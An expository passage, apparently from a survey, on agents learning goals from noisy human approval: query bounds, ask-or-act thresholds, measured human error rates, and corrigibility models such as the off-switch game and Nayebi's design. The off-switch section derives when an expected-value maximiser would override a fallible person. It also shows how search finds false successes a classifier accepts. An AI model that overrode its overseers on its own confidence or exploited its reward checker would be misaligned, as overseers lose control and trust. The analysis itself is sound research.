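queries. H is the number of steps in one attempt, which appears because the agent learns a separate reward for each step. dim(F) measures how many different patterns of answers the family F can express, and for weighted sums of d features it is roughly d. The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Since γ is squared, a person who is right 60% of the time (γ = 0.1) may need nine times as many queries as one who is right 80% of the time.

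The square comes from the way the examples are chosen. After N queries, the most that the candidate models can disagree about any stored example shrinks roughly as dim(F)/√N. Once this is below γ/2, the fitted model is on the same side of one half as f\* for every stored example. Solving for N gives roughly dim(F)²/γ².

This is also why the bound doesn't grow with the number of steps the agent takes in its environment. The queries only have to determine f\*, the person's pattern of answers, and more steps produce more examples to classify without making f\* more complicated. A more accurate policy likewise requires more exploration but not more queries, because the reward labels are already exactly right.

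Kong and Yang tested this in a simulated task with 20 states, two steps per attempt and five features, where a program generated the noisy answers. At a margin of 0.05, the agent came within 0.01 of the best possible score after about 150 queries and 2,000 environment steps. To come within 0.02, it needed about 70 chosen queries or about 200 random ones. The formula, without its constants and logarithms, would give 2 × 25/0.0025 = 20,000 queries for this task. It therefore helps predict how the number of queries grows, but not how many questions a person would need to answer.

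### Where the assumptions fail for people

The margin has to hold for every example, but real tasks have borderline cases. If a book leans halfway out of its slot, the owner might say yes half the time, and one such state is enough to break the assumption. Not knowing γ is a smaller problem, because the agent can start with a high guess and halve it until a check on the fitted model succeeds, which adds only a logarithmic factor. Kong and Yang also prove a result that allows rare borderline cases, but it requires the agent to set a finer margin the longer it explores. The theorem then loses its most attractive feature, because the query bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of practice attempts.

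A lenient judge can break the assumption even when the answers are informative. If an owner approves 60% of failures and 90% of successes, J is 0.3 and each yes still multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. But f\* is above one half for both failures and successes, so the agent would reward everything. To tell them apart, it would need to know the two rates and set the cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9.

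The theorem also requires the probability of a yes to stay fixed for a given example. If the owner becomes stricter as the robot improves, there is no single f\* for the agent to learn.

The biggest difficulty is Kong and Yang's definition of success. They define an example as good if the person would approve it more than half the time, so a consistent mistake is impossible by definition. If the owner approves the teetering book every time it is shown from the side, then f\* = 1 for that photograph, which is as far from one half as possible. Under the theorem, this would be a noise-free answer, and the agent would learn from very few queries that a book about to fall is a success.

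## How sure should the agent be before it acts, and when should it ask again?

After one yes from the careful owner, the bookshelf robot puts the probability that the book is properly shelved at 0.69. Whether this is enough for it to count the task as done and drive away depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that driving away gains b if the book is safe and loses c if it is about to fall, while holding back gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability of success, driving away is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is above zero when

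p > c/(b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 0.9. At 0.69 the robot would lose about 2.1 on average by driving away, so it should hold back or ask again.

The same formula also gives the ratio of loss to gain that would justify a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 makes sense if the loss from a false success is 19 times the gain from a real one, and 0.5 makes sense if the loss and gain are equal.

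### The price of a question

An answer is worth something only if it could change what the robot does. At 0.69 the robot would otherwise hold back and earn nothing. If it asks the careful owner again (a = m = 0.1) and gets an independent yes, the probability rises to 0.95 and it drives away. After a no, the probability drops to 0.2 and it holds back. So it drives away from a real success with probability p(1 − m) and from a failure with probability (1 − p)a, and the question is worth

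p(1 − m)b − (1 − p)ac ≈ 0.623 − 0.277 ≈ 0.35

The robot should ask if the owner's time and patience cost less than 0.35, in the same units as b.

If the robot is already above the threshold, it would drive away without asking, so the comparison changes. A question then prevents some losses, because the owner rejects most failures, but it also forfeits some gains, because the owner rejects a few successes. The question is worth (1 − p)(1 − a)c − pmb. Together the two formulas divide the probabilities into three regions, which depend on the price of a question:

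| Price of one question | Hold back | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.05 | below 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.98 | above 0.98 |
| 0.5 | below 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.93 | above 0.93 |
| more than 0.72 | below 0.90 | never | above 0.90 |

A question is worth the most, 0.72, when the robot's probability is exactly at the threshold. It is still worth 0.31 at a probability of 0.95, even though driving away already has a positive expected value there. The threshold c/(b + c) is therefore the right rule for a robot that can't ask any more questions, or for which asking is too burdensome. A robot that can easily ask again should be surer than the threshold requires before it acts.

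The middle region also depends on the owner. If a and m are both 0.3, free questions are worth asking only between 0.79 and 0.95. If J = 0, the region is empty.

### Planning several questions

The table gives the value of asking only one more question, so it can understate how useful asking is. At a probability of 0.2, a single question is worth nothing, because even a yes raises the probability only to 0.69 and the robot would still hold back. But several yeses in a row would be enough for it to act.

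In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. An inspector updates the odds after each observation and stops when the odds cross an upper or a lower limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, as long as the observations are independent.

For the careful owner, with a starting probability of 0.2 and 0.05 deducted per question, the robot does best if it drives away once the yeses outnumber the noes by three and gives up once the noes outnumber the yeses by one. It asks 1.6 questions per photograph on average, and drives away from 89% of successes and about 0.1% of failures. After the deductions, it gains about 0.09 per photograph. Driving away at a lead of two yeses, where the probability of success first passes 0.9, would gain only a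 third as much.

All of this assumes that the answers are independent. If the owner's false approvals all come from teetering books, which look fine in every side view, three yeses in a row leave the probability of success at 0.65. The robot would estimate that probability at above 0.99 and would lose about 2.5 on average each time it drove away after three yeses.

C. K. Chow studied a related problem in the 1950s, for machines that read printed characters and could pass a doubtful one to a person. Under Chow's rule, the machine should decline to decide when its probability of being wrong exceeds the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error. For a robot whose owner never makes mistakes, this means acting without asking only if 1 − p is below 0.05/9, which requires p to be above 0.994. The robot should act at a lower p when its owner is less reliable, so the limit was 0.98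 with the fallible owner in the table.

### Questions that help later

An answer about one photograph also improves the goal model, so it can be worth more than these calculations suggest. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) analysed a simple case in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions with uncertain outcomes and never sees how much a person values them. The agent can ask about one of the actions, but it incurs a penalty of 1 for doing so.

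Several natural strategies do badly. Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, never asks, because asking reduces reward by 1 and is never the best immediate action. An agent that asks at fixed intervals forever has a total shortfall in reward that grows in proportion to time. One that asks only during an initial phase may settle permanently on the wrong action. Jeon and Van Roy proved that a method that compares the reward a choice is expected to sacrifice with the information it should provide avoids all three problems. Its total shortfall grows more slowly than time, so the share of steps it spends on questions must shrink toward zero.

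By this standard, the bookshelf robot's fixed schedule of one query every 250 steps was fine for three hours of practice but would be wasteful over several years. Jeon and Van Roy's model doesn't cover consistent mistakes, because it defines the person's preference by how they answer on average, as Kong and Yang's theorem did.

It is also unclear how much careful timing helps in practice. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) had a simulated robot arm ask for help only when its learning stalled or got worse. The arm learned to pick up a cube every time and used 13.2% of its allowance of questions, while an arm that always asked used 26.6%. But an arm that asked at random moments also succeeded every time and used 12.6%. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think this happened because the task was simple, so help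 was about equally useful at any moment.

### How existing systems choose a threshold

Some of the systems below learn their threshold from past mistakes, and others use a fixed number that worked in tests. None calculates it from the downsides of acting and holding back.

Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, trained a simulated car to weave through slower traffic on a highway. A classifier chose between staying in lane, moving left and moving right, and gave a confidence for its choice. When the confidence fell below a threshold, the car paused and asked a person to demonstrate the right action, rather than to approve a result. To set the threshold, they tested the classifier on demonstrations held out of training and took the average confidence of its wrong choices. They did this separately for each part of the classifier, since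 it might be confidently wrong in one kind of traffic and needlessly hesitant in another.

| Who decided when to demonstrate | Demonstrations | Time spent in collision after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trying to anticipate what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Car, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Car, with learned thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes afterwards | 547 | 0% |
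| Car with learned thresholds, plus teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

The learned thresholds halved the number of demonstrations but didn't eliminate collisions. The remaining collisions happened when the car was confident but wrong, so it never asked. Only a teacher who was watching could correct those mistakes. Corrections alone also worked, but the car had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the combined method. The only teacher was one of the two researchers, so other people might get different results.

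Averaging the confidence of past mistakes lets through mistakes with above-average confidence and ignores how bad a mistake would be. Chernova and Veloso suggest using the highest confidence among past mistakes instead when more caution is needed. They also describe a case in which the car would never stop asking. If an obstacle is straight ahead and both sides are clear, the teacher sometimes goes left and sometimes right, so the classifier never becomes confident. The bookshelf robot could also keep asking about a book that leans halfway out of its slot if the owner approves that position half the time.

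A threshold that falls too quickly causes a different problem. Yu, Eshghi and Lemon (2017), in *Learning how to learn*, built a program that learned words for colours and shapes from a simulated tutor, and asked only about objects it was unsure of. With the threshold fixed at 0.95, it reached 87% accuracy after 500 objects. When the threshold dropped by 0.05 after every ten objects, accuracy levelled off at about 76% after only 50, because the program accepted its own guesses and no longer received corrections. A version that learned when to raise or lower the threshold, between 0.65 and 0.95, reached about 85% with less work for the tutor.

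#### Asking when the outcome is uncertain

Some agents ask for help based on how uncertain their future reward is. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find their way through small grid worlds. The agent learns the average of its total future reward R, as most reinforcement learning agents do, and also the average of R². From these it calculates the variance,

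Var(R) = E[R²] − E[R]²

and calls an expert if the variance reaches a set limit. In a slippery world with traps, the variance was highest next to the traps, where one wrong move ended the attempt. The agent needed no expert during training, yet used its calls at least as well as agents that had made thousands of calls while learning.

For a task that ends in success (R = 1) or failure (R = 0), the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. It peaks at p = 0.5 and is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent treats a likely failure the same as a likely success. If the agent is certain to fail, the variance is zero and it won't ask for help. Singi and colleagues reason that help makes less difference when the outcome is certain, but this seems wrong if the expert could have rescued the agent. They also assume the expert always gives good advice.

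#### Asking when stuck

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, studied robots that get into situations they can't undo, such as pushing an object off the table. Their method, PAINT (proactive agent interventions), trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the robot can still return to where it started, and requests a reset when this falls below 0.5. In two simulated tasks with objects, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. A threshold that is too low can leave a robot stuck for a long time before it requests a reset, and one that is too high can trigger needless resets. Xie and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.5 worked well on every task they tried.

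The classifier also needs labels, which a program supplied in these experiments. PAINT needs fewer labels because a stuck robot stays stuck. It first requests a label for the middle step of an attempt. If the robot was still free then, it got stuck later or not at all, so PAINT next requests a label for the middle of the second half, and so on. For 500 steps, this takes about nine labels instead of 500.

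In one maze, Xie and colleagues tested a version of PAINT that asked for a label only when the classifier's estimate was close to 0.5 and otherwise used the classifier's prediction. This cut the number of labels from about 3,000 to fewer than 100, with similar success. Asking about the most uncertain cases had worked poorly for the bookshelf robot. The results probably differ because PAINT's classifier only estimates whether the robot is stuck, while a programmed reward defines success in the maze. A wrong estimate therefore doesn't give the robot a false goal to pursue.

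One wrong label sends the halving method's search into the wrong half of the attempt. Xie and colleagues tested this in the maze by making some labels wrong with probability 0.2. To compensate, they asked about a run of ten neighbouring states and took the majority answer. The agent then succeeded 60% of the time when the errors marked stuck states as free, and 80% when they marked free states near the trenches as stuck. Asking about fewer neighbours gave worse results. These errors were random, whereas a person who misjudges one state would probably also misjudge the nearly identical states next to it, making the majority answer less reliable.

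Xie and colleagues point out another limitation. If a robot hasn't yet encountered a certain way of getting stuck, the classifier may assign high confidence to everything being fine, and the robot then asks for help much too late.

#### Requiring confidence twice

Zhang and colleagues required a rating above 0.95 on two frames in a row, but this rule offers less protection than it may seem to. The control system runs ten times a second, so the second frame shows almost the same view as the first, and the classifier's errors on the two frames are not independent. If they were, a false approval rate of 1% per frame would fall to 0.01% for two in a row. The rule filters out a flicker in the rating but does little about a book that looks safe from one side.

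The system never uses its own predictions as success labels. When the classifier detects a success, the robot receives the reward even if the detection is wrong, but the image enters the training data as a provisional failure unless a person confirms the success. Changes to the classifier take effect gradually, and only after the updated version reaches 92% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) on images kept out of training. In changed lighting, the full system succeeded at pushing candy in 93% of trials and at putting away a medicine box in 73%, compared with 70% and 47% without the adapting classifier.

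Treating unconfirmed images as failures mislabels some real successes, which go unconfirmed because the person was slow or because the classifier detected them first and ended the attempt. Zhang and colleagues accept this bias because a false success can do more damage, but it means a rating of 0.95 doesn't correspond to a 95% chance of success.

### Why searching weakens a threshold

When goal states are rare, even a classifier with a low false approval rate can accept as many failures as successes. Suppose a robot can reach 1,000 states, of which 10 are goal states. Its classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the other states (a = 0.01) and wrongly rejects 10% of the goal states (m = 0.1). It accepts 9 goal states and about 10 of the 990 others, so only 48% of the states it accepts are goal states. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, 99% of the states it accepts would be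 successes.

With the penalties used above, a robot that drove away from every accepted state would lose 4.2 on average. Training is likely to make this worse, because the policy doesn't visit the accepted states evenly and false successes can be easier to reach. For example, leaving a book on the front edge of the shelf takes less precision than sliding it into a slot. If the robot were ten times as likely to end up in any given false success as in any given real one, only 8% of its apparent successes would be real.

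More practice also gives the robot more chances to find a failure that the classifier accepts. If the classifier accepts each failure independently with probability a = 0.01, a robot that tries 100 different failures has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets accepted. After 500, the chance is above 99%. For 90% of the accepted states to be goal states, a would have to be about 0.001 rather than 0.01. If the robot could reach 100,000 states and still only 10 of them were goal states, a would have to be about 0.00001.

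Raising the threshold helps only if it removes more false successes than real ones, and it won't help with a teetering book rated 0.99. Asking a person about each accepted state can help more. If the careful owner's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the owner approves about 8 of the 9 goal states and 1 of the 10 others. This raises the share of goal states from 48% to 89%, just short of 90%. If the owner makes the same mistakes as the classifier, the share doesn't improve.

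### Calibration outside the training data

The threshold formula requires a *calibrated* classifier, meaning that, for example, nine in ten of the states it rates at 0.9 are goal states. A classifier can be calibrated on its training images and badly miscalibrated during practice, even if each type of image looks the same as before.

One reason is that the mix of successes and failures in the training images can differ from the mix the robot encounters. Suppose half the training images show successes, but only 1% of the states the robot visits are goal states. A rating of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 on the training images. Under Bayes' rule, the robot has to multiply these odds by 1/99, the odds of success in its actual surroundings, which gives a probability of only 16%. This error is fairly easy to correct if the robot's success rate is known, but early in practice that rate is one of the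 things the robot has yet to learn.

It is harder to correct for unfamiliar states. Chernova and Veloso give the example of training points arranged in a ring around an empty centre. Many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring, where they have seen no examples. Their car therefore also measured the distance from its current situation to the most similar one in its training data, and asked for help if this was more than three times the typical distance between neighbouring examples. Each situation consisted of four numbers: the car's lane and its distances to three other cars. A useful measure of distance is much harder to define for camera images, because a small shift of the camera changes thousands of pixels while a falling book may change only a few.

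Changes in the scene can also make a classifier less accurate. In the medicine-box task of Zhang and colleagues, a fixed classifier ended up agreeing with the human labels only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The adapting classifier dropped to about 65% after one change of scene and recovered to about 91%, but it recovered because people kept confirming successes. A robot that uses its own confidence to decide when to involve people may not ask for help when that confidence has become unreliable.

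### Deferring to people who make mistakes

So far the robot has treated its owner's answer as information it can weigh against its own estimate. A harder question is whether it should let a person stop it even when it is sure the person is wrong.

The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a simple model of this. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones.

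If the person makes mistakes, the calculation is the same as for a free question. Waiting is better than acting only if

p/(1 − p) < (1 − a)c / (mb)

With b = 1 and c = 9, a robot facing the careful owner should wait unless its probability of success is above 0.988. This threshold falls to 0.955 if a and m are both 0.3, and to 0.9 if the owner's answers are coin flips. So the more mistakes people make, the less reason a robot has to defer to them, at least if it simply maximises expected value.

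This reasoning depends on p, which is only the robot's own estimate. A robot whose search has found a false success may be 99% sure that it's real, and would then override the owner when the owner's judgment was most needed. The robot can't easily tell this kind of confidence from justified confidence, which is an argument for deferring more than the formula recommends.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design in which deference doesn't depend on the robot's confidence. (An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.) Instead of a single reward, the agent has five, in order of priority:

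1. waiting for the person, which scores +1, while acting immediately or switching itself off scores −1
2. keeping the off switch working
3. sending only true messages
4. avoiding actions that close off future options
5. doing the task, with a reward that can't exceed a fixed limit

The weights ensure that lower priorities can't outweigh higher ones. For example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and any irreversible action incurs the full penalty. If the agent then acts immediately instead of waiting, it loses 14 points (from +7 to −7) and can gain at most 13 elsewhere. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game an agent whose weights meet these conditions always waits, whatever the person knows and however often they make mistakes. If the agent has learned the five rewards only approximately, the probability of a violation stays below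 a limit that depends on the size of the errors.

Always waiting for the person's decision can lead to worse results when the person is unreliable. If p is 0.99 and the owner answers wrongly 30% of the time, whether the proposal would succeed or fail, acting is worth 0.90 on average and waiting is worth 0.67. The loss is larger when the robot has a bad proposal. At p = 0.2, the robot could hold back and lose nothing, but if it waits for the same owner's decision, it loses about 2 on average because the owner approves too many failures. In Nayebi's design, the agent still puts the proposal forward, since switching itself off scores −1. The rule about true messages doesn't require it to volunteer its doubts either, because staying silent doesn't count as sending a false message.

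Nayebi shows that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that switching the agent off does no harm on average, and that the person always does so when the available information suggests it would be better. The second assumption means the proof doesn't cover the lenient owner. The design does guarantee that the person gets to decide, which is useful if the agent's estimates are worse than they look but harmful if the person's are.

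#### When nobody can undo a mistake

Both the off-switch game and the bookshelf queries rely on a person to recognise a bad result or proposal. Vanessa Kosoy's theory of *delegative reinforcement learning* relies instead on a person who can act safely. At each step, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to a human advisor.

Delegation is meant to avoid *traps*, mistakes that permanently destroy the chance of doing well. PAINT learns to recognise irreversible situations by getting into them, which is acceptable when someone can put the object back on the table. If no one can, the agent must learn about the danger without experiencing it. A delegating agent therefore keeps a range of hypotheses about its surroundings and the advisor's behaviour, and discards those that become very unlikely. It acts on its own only when it is confident enough that the advisor might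 have taken the same action. It can generalise from similar situations, so it doesn't need to have seen the advisor in exactly the same one.

In the basic version of the theory, the agent does almost as well as possible over a long enough future if the advisor never falls into a trap and always has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. So the agent can learn to do much better than an advisor who is safe but quite bad at the task. A later version allows the advisor a small risk of causing permanent damage.

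The agent must also be more cautious the further ahead it plans, which fits the threshold formula. If an action would gain 1 and a trap would lose 1 on each of the next 999 steps, then c = 999 and the agent needs to be 99.9% sure before acting. Over 99,999 steps, it needs to be 99.999% sure. Few classifiers trained on human answers could support that much confidence, so the agent would have to delegate often at first. Delegation also gives up a major advantage of learning from approval, because the advisor must be able to do the task, however slowly or clumsily, and not just recognise when it has gone well.

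## How reliable are people when they approve results?

The thresholds in the previous section depend on the owner's error rates, and the careful owner's a = m = 0.1 was an assumption. Measured rates vary widely with the kind of question and how often people are asked. Annotators who check finished work against written rules agree about 90% of the time or more. People clicking through permission prompts approved a plainly dangerous command more than 80% of the time.

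### How often two judges agree

Researchers who build tests for agents often have two people judge the same attempt independently. In *PROVE* (2026), the first annotator judged simulated robots by a fixed rubric, using several views of the final scene and a full replay for ambiguous cases. A second annotator judged 1,000 of the same attempts and agreed with the first on 95.4% of them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged agents that operate phones, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time.

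Overall agreement can overstate annotators' reliability when successes are rare. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators agreed on 98.6% of one computer agent's attempts, but the reported scores imply that only about one attempt in 20 succeeded, so most of the agreement was about obvious failures. When one annotator judged an attempt successful, the other agreed only about 87% of the time.

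If two judges make independent errors at the same rate e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of cases. Agreement of 95.4% then implies an error rate of about 2.4%, and 88.4% implies about 6.2%, both lower than the careful owner's. But judges who make the same mistake, such as accepting the teetering book, also agree, so the real error rates could be much higher.

Comparing people's approvals with a program's verdicts is an imperfect test of their reliability, because the program can be wrong too. In *RITE* (2026), three people judged each of 100 attempts by shopping agents, with the correct evidence in front of them. The reported figures imply that the majority accepted 22 of the 31 attempts that an automatic check had marked as unsolved. These could be false approvals, but *RITE* attributes them to an overly strict check. The robot data give some support to that kind of explanation. The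 simulator's built-in success test and *PROVE*'s new evaluator gave different verdicts on 8,677 attempts, and annotators who saw neither verdict agreed with the new evaluator 95.4% of the time.

### Inattention and fatigue

Careful checking takes effort, and people don't keep it up for every question. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. This gap doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless and a first plan often needs changing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier approval rate of 93% for prompts.

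Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

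If an approval is taken to mean "the command is safe", the testers' false approval rate over the whole study was 0.864. Their false rejection rate is unknown, but if it was 0.03, in line with the share of prompts that ordinary users reject, label informativeness J would be about 0.11. An approval would then multiply the odds that a command is safe by only 1.12. A rejection would be more informative, dividing those odds by about 4.5. After 50 prompts, J would be about 0.02.

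These numbers can't be used as error rates for the bookshelf owner, because they measure approval of commands before they run, whereas the owner judges a finished result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a developer whose own files were at risk, and probably less sense of which commands were normal. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic published the study in support of replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result, although presentation is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

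The decline over a session could be due to fatigue or habit, or it could arise because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

People's tendency to read less closely when almost every question deserves a yes probably does carry over. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, one of whom had checked an agent's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The same could happen late in the bookshelf robot's practice, when most of its images would show real successes and the owner might approve the occasional teetering book without looking properly.

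People who are asked for approval too often also turn the requests off. As of June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules broad enough to let practically any command run without a prompt. A designer who adds queries to make an agent safer may therefore get fewer considered answers.

Long sessions don't always wear people down, though. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people train a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative messages. The researchers expected feedback to decline as the novelty faded, but the number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. This result concerns how often people respond, not how accurately, but it suggests that they stay engaged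 longer when they can see their feedback helping.

### Missing information

Someone can pay close attention and still approve a failure if nothing they look at reveals it. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes had a silent defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, yet remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others saw such evidence and misinterpreted it.

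Asking people how sure they were would therefore not have identified many of these false approvals. Recording how active they were would not have either, since someone can run several tests without running the one that matters.

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that professional developers struggle to review code written by agents and sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. When a developer approves code because it passed the tests, that approval adds almost no information beyond the test results.

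Showing people more detail doesn't necessarily make their approvals more reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checking a computer-using agent's work missed small but consequential errors when the display listed every step with summaries in between. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors.

Too little context can make people's feedback just as unreliable. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned Atari games from people's choices between short clips. With human feedback, the agent failed to beat the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

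When a clip ends before the task does, people also have to guess what would have happened next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) models how this guess depends on their beliefs about the agent's ability. A person who overestimates the agent may prefer a risky route to a safe one because they expect the agent to manage it. Asking about a finished result avoids much of this problem if the result is stable, but an owner who sees a book near the edge may still have to guess whether it will stay there.

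### Ambiguous criteria

People can also see the same result clearly and disagree about whether it is good enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a shared software project, reviewed software patches without being told who or what had written them. The patches included 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these.

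If the original decisions were all correct, the false rejection rate was 0.32. With so few patches, the underlying rate could be between about 0.20 and 0.46. But many of these rejections were probably not mistakes about whether the code worked. On average, the maintainers rated the patches about 90% of the way to acceptable, and they were asked whether they would merge them, which depends on style and project standards as well as function. They were also reviewing old issues without their usual automatic checks.

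An agent that treats every such "no" as a failure will learn to avoid working code because of its style. METR asked maintainers to give a reason for each rejection, which allows a learning system to separate rejections over style from rejections of code that doesn't work. But people find it harder to agree on reasons. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two annotators reviewed 185 attempts by computer-using agents. They agreed 87.6% of the time on whether any control failure had occurred, but chose exactly the same set of failure labels only 63.2% of the time.

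One person's standards can also change over time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* identifies people's subjective and changing criteria for correctness as one of the main difficulties in checking an agent. An owner who at first accepts any upright book may later want the spines aligned. The owner's earlier approvals were correct at the time, but they no longer match the goal.

### More praise than criticism

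In the cake-baking study, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Most participants already favoured positive messages in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, which counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first suspicion that the robot's improvement explained the high share.

This resembles the lenient owner, whose false approval rate is higher than their false rejection rate. The study doesn't provide an error rate, though, because participants weren't asked whether a goal had been reached. They could send messages at any time, and some meant them as encouragement. Not everyone is lenient, as METR's maintainers show. A person who has to live with the result may be stricter than one who is helping a cartoon robot learn.

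### Simulated teachers

Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often test learning methods on programs that imitate flawed people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used set of these *simulated teachers*. Each one compares two clips of the agent's behavior using a programmed score, but departs from the correct answer in a specified way.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, adapted the teachers to good-or-bad labels for single clips. Their program gives a clip a score S between 0 and 1 and labels it good if S is above 0.5. It then applies one of five flaws, chosen at random for each label:

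| Flaw | What the program does | Mild setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | says "good" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(S − 0.5))) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| Myopic | multiplies a moment's weight by λ for each step before the end of the clip | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.85 |
| Mistake | flips the label with a fixed probability | 10% | 20% |
| Skip | discards the label with a fixed probability | 10% | 25% |
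| Equal | gives the label 0.5 if S is within δ of the boundary | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |

Overall, the mild setting altered 16% of labels and the strong setting 28%. With λ = 0.9, the last ten steps of each 50-step clip carried about 65% of the weight.

As *Residual Reward Models* (2025) explains, a stochastic teacher is unreliable mainly on close cases, while a mistake teacher gets easy and hard cases wrong equally often. Kim and colleagues' settings blur this distinction because their stochastic teacher, with β = 1, is almost random on every clip. Since S can't exceed 1, even a perfect clip gets a "good" only 62% of the time, and the worst possible clip gets one 38% of the time. This teacher accounts for nearly half of the altered labels in the mild setting. With β = 20, a clip scoring 0.6 would get a "good" 88% of the time and one scoring 0.9 almost always, which is closer to a person who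 hesitates only over borderline cases.

#### How well they match people

A 10% mistake rate is plausible. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that people mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. In *MENTOR* (2024), human labels differed from a program's in 10% to 20% of cases, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which human labellers disagreed with each other around 25% of the time. The last two figures measure disagreement, so they aren't directly comparable with mistake rates.

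The effect of errors at this level depends on the task. In the Atari experiments, adding mistakes at the human rate to simulated labels had little effect on performance in most games but seriously reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge. Lee and colleagues found that two leading algorithms performed well with skipped and equal answers but often poorly with wrong ones.

The kinds of errors people make are harder to imitate. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a maze example in which the human noticed that a simulated ant was heading in the right direction, but the scripted teacher's answer did not account for this. They disagreed because the program was wrong. Randomly flipping the program's answers would make them less accurate without making them more like a person's.

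In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, and had 50 people judge each pair of clips. In the first round, the crowd's majority matched an error-free program on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The crowd's first-round labels still produced better policies than the program's on all three tasks.

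The policies trained on human labels were ahead at first but later fell behind those trained on the program's labels. After the final round of feedback, they reached 61% of the benchmark score for standing, compared with 96% for the policies trained on the program's labels. The gaps for walking and running were smaller. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people have more trouble guiding a policy once its behavior is close to the target.

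This fits the idea that people struggle with close cases, but another result doesn't. Agreement within the crowd rose during training from about 0.1 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people had been guessing on close cases, agreement should have fallen as the cases became harder. They may instead have relied on the same visible features, which didn't fully match the programmed score. For example, the "walking" policy trained on human feedback ended up running.

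Missing answers aren't random either. In the first round, most of the crowd answered "cannot tell" for 27 of 200 pairs, which is close to the mild skip rate. But the 26 Pac-Man teachers of Cederborg and colleagues stayed silent 30% of the time, and the value of their feedback depended on what they had been told silence would mean. Their feedback led to average scores of 447 and 371 on the two boards when they were told that the agent would take silence as approval, and 459 and 410 when they were told that silence would mean the agent could have done better. A program that discards labels at random doesn't reproduce this effect.

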